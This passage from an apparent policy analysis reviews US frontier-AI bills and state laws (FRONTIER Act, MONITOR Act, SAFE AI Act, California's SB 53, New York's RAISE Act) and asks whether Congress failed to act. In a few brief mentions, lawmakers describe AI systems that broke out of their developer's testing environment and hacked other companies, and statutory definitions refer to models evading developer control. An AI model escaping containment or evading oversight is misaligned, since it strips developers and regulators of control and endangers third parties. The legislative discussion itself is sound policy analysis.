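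| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records at any time |

A company could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the company could challenge either.

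These duties cover what Trahan and Warren wanted to know in 2024. An auditor checking whether a company follows its own framework would have to find out which products skipped a review and who allowed it. But the public would see only a redacted report, not the evidence given to the auditor. The incident rule applies to a loss of control, so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, and Casar would not have needed to ask whether OpenAI had told any agency.

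The bill's weakest part is its safety standard. A verifier would check whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could justify a great deal of risk under that test, and the company would supply most of the evidence for the benefits. The agency in charge could also raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them.

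By December Trahan had revised the bill, and two stronger proposals had appeared. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The bill comes closest to what Altman asked for in 2023 and told Cruz in 2025 would be disastrous. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect put into law what the Trump administration already does.

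The SAFE AI Act comes from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before any use, including internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The government's testing centre, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, could limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require a set amount of human oversight, which would let it forbid AI research that runs without people. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Most of the act would take effect after 18 months.

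| Bill | Central duty | Sponsors | Furthest stage known | Named or likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Submit large models to federal tests | Hawley, Blumenthal | Referred to Senate Commerce, September 2025 | 60-vote rule; Johnson and Trump |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Do not punish staff who report dangers | Grassley and five others | Referred to the Senate health and labour committee, May 2025 | No action by the committee |
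| GUARD Act | Keep minors off companion chatbots | Hawley, Blumenthal | Introduced, October 2025; no floor vote known | Dispute over age checks |
| FRONTIER Act | Publish safety frameworks; accept outside audits | Obernolte and Trahan in July 2026; Trahan for the revision | In House committees | Preemption of state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Get approval before release | Schiff | Introduced, December 2026 | One month left in this Congress |
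| SAFE AI Act | Meet government standards, with evaluators on site | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Discussion draft | 18-month delay; one Republican |

None of the three December 2026 proposals overrides stronger state laws, which may make the proposals harder to pass. For companies and many Republicans, the main appeal of a federal law was a single national rule. Obernolte presented the July bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says the two are still talking. In October the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published Londono's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026), a critique of another proposal, from Maria Cantwell. Londono argued that a federal framework helps only if it replaces state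 laws, because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

### The laws that did pass

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Websites must remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request, and the FTC enforces this requirement. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025), a law firm's list of AI bills, showed no other bill enacted by December 2025.

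Cruz and Klobuchar wrote the bill in 2024, after classmates of a Texas teenager used an app to make fake nude pictures of her. That June, Cruz held a hearing in Dallas where victims and their families spoke. The hearing helped the bill become law, but it was about victims, and the law places duties on people who post images and on the websites that host them, not on developers of image generators.

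The Senate Commerce Committee approved TAKE IT DOWN on 31 July 2024 together with S. 4178, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law and which Kwon had endorsed in his letter to senators. S. 4178 never reached a vote in the full Senate and died when that Congress ended, while TAKE IT DOWN became law less than ten months after the committee vote. Several large platforms supported TAKE IT DOWN, the public understood the harm at once, and only two House members voted against it. No comparable group of victims stood behind S. 4178, which concerned a small government testing office.

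The most important vote on frontier AI was about state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Cruz backed a version in the Senate that tied the ban to federal broadband money. Blackburn negotiated a shorter ban with him, withdrew her support, and then proposed removing it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis against. Blackburn was concerned about Tennessee's musicians, whose voices a state law protects against AI imitation. She had questioned Altman on their behalf in 2023 and 2025.

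Without that vote, the state laws that followed might have been unenforceable. On 29 September 2025, the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their testing bill, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report on each new model when they release it. Developers must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects some staff who report dangers, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation.

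New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and its duties begin in 2027. Illinois has since passed its own law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three together because all deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

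Europe went further on training data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, including OpenAI, to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on, though the summary need not list individual works. Tillis had asked OpenAI in 2023 what records it kept of copyrighted material, and learned very little. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks, take security measures and report serious incidents.

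These laws also leave out much of what the senators had asked for. Kennedy asked in 2023 which tests a model must pass before release. SB 53 requires a company to publish its testing method, but the company still chooses the tests and decides what counts as passing. California created a legal duty to disclose but no duty to be safe. Still, a company can no longer quietly change its published safety framework or ignore it without risk.

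### What connects the hearings to the laws

Bills seldom list their sources, so one that doesn't mention a hearing may still have been influenced by one. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill's opening statement of purpose mentions no hearing, letter or witness, but says the bill aims to provide Congress with "the empirical data, lessons, and insights necessary for Federal oversight". That fairly describes what the hearings had failed to obtain. The bill would also require companies to hand over weights and training data, which is a far stronger demand than any question a senator had sent.

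The whistleblower bill is more closely connected to the letters and hearings. Senator Chuck Grassley asked OpenAI for its employment contracts in August 2024, and his office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* gives restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements as the reason for the bill. Three of the four witnesses at the September 2024 hearing had asked for whistleblower protection. But OpenAI's whistleblowers had sent Grassley their complaint before he wrote to the company, so the complaint probably prompted both his letter and the bill.

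The sponsors of the 2026 bills mostly cite events as their reason for them. The release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office announcing the FRONTIER Act includes a statement about an AI system that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" that week. Jacobs also mentioned models that had escaped their tests and hacked other companies.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk is stronger evidence that the federal text derives at least partly from California's SB 53. The definition covers a single incident that causes 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The model must have helped with a weapon, evaded its developer's control, or acted without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft. SB 53 has the same thresholds, the same three routes and the same list of crimes. The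 summary from Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the ones the bill would displace.

California's SB 53 in turn came out of a state process. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice, and Senator Scott Wiener drew on their report for SB 53. A month before the veto, and three weeks after replying to Schatz and his colleagues, Jason Kwon of OpenAI wrote to Wiener opposing SB 1047 and arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. Federal inaction was useful to a company in OpenAI's position, because it could support a national law without having to comply with one.

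One hearing is clearly linked to a bill, and that bill would loosen regulation. At the May 2025 hearing, Cruz announced that he would propose a "regulatory sandbox" in which AI companies could apply for exemptions from federal rules, a plan he had obviously made before any witness spoke. He introduced it as the SANDBOX Act that September.

### Whether Congress failed

Some members of Congress have been its harshest critics. At the July 2023 hearing, every senator who spoke mentioned the harm done by social media and the need to avoid the same delay. Klobuchar warned that Congress could "decay into not just partisanship but inaction". In September 2026, Schiff wrote that Congress had failed on social media and could not fail again (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). That week, Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders (Office of Rep.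 Lori Trahan). Committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The House then left for a six-week recess.

The executive branch has meanwhile acted without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A president can drop such a demand as easily as he made it, and a court may ask what law authorizes it. People who want audits and people who fear presidential power therefore both have reason to prefer an act of Congress.

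Defenders of restraint have a good argument that Congress was right not to pass a licensing law in 2023. No standard tests existed then, Smith couldn't say where the threshold for a licence should be, and Dally told senators that uncontrollable general AI was science fiction. A law passed that year would probably have set its limits in the wrong place and been hard to amend. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how governments have since moved from discussing licences towards published safety frameworks. Waiting let Congress see that approach tried in California first. Johnson's argument that Congress should "not smother American innovation" is more about the burden of regulation than its timing, and it applies in any year.

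But the case for restraint applies to only some of what Congress left undone. Protecting whistleblowers requires no threshold, test standards or new agency, and it doesn't delay any model. Compulsory incident reports would add almost as little burden, and three witnesses from very different positions supported them in 2023. Congress also never voted these ideas down. The testing bill stayed in committee, which shows only that the people who control the agenda did not want a vote, not that a majority thought the bill unwise. The one time senators voted on a sweeping proposal about AI rules, 99 of them chose to keep the states' power to regulate.

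A more patient view is that hearings prepare laws that pass years later. Proposals for licences, audits, recall powers and incident reports have all moved from testimony in 2023 into detailed bills. Many of the same people are still involved, including Hawley and Blumenthal, who have worked together on the subject throughout. Russell's idea of safety brakes reappears in a bill by Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require a "kill switch" under human control.

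The history of social media supports this view but also shows its limits. Congress questioned Zuckerberg over two days in April 2018, after a data scandal. In October 2021, former Facebook employee Frances Haugen testified about internal research on the harm to teenagers before a subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. Four months later, Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, after hearings that included one where Zuckerberg apologized to bereaved parents.

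Hearings with strong internal evidence can build a large majority, at least in one chamber. The House never voted on the Senate's bill. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reported that House members were still divided over whether the bill should override state laws and how to enforce it, more than seven years after Zuckerberg first testified. The dispute over state laws also divides supporters of the FRONTIER Act.

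AI hearings have produced nothing quite like Haugen's documents. Saunders and Toner described what they had seen but brought no internal files, and Hawley has published none of the documents he requested from Meta. If the comparison holds, internal records would do more to advance a frontier safety law than further testimony. The July 2026 break-in may have had a similar effect, because Congress had three serious proposals within five months.

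Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control the next Congress, which gives Trahan, Schiff and Blumenthal a better chance of a committee vote, but the bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.
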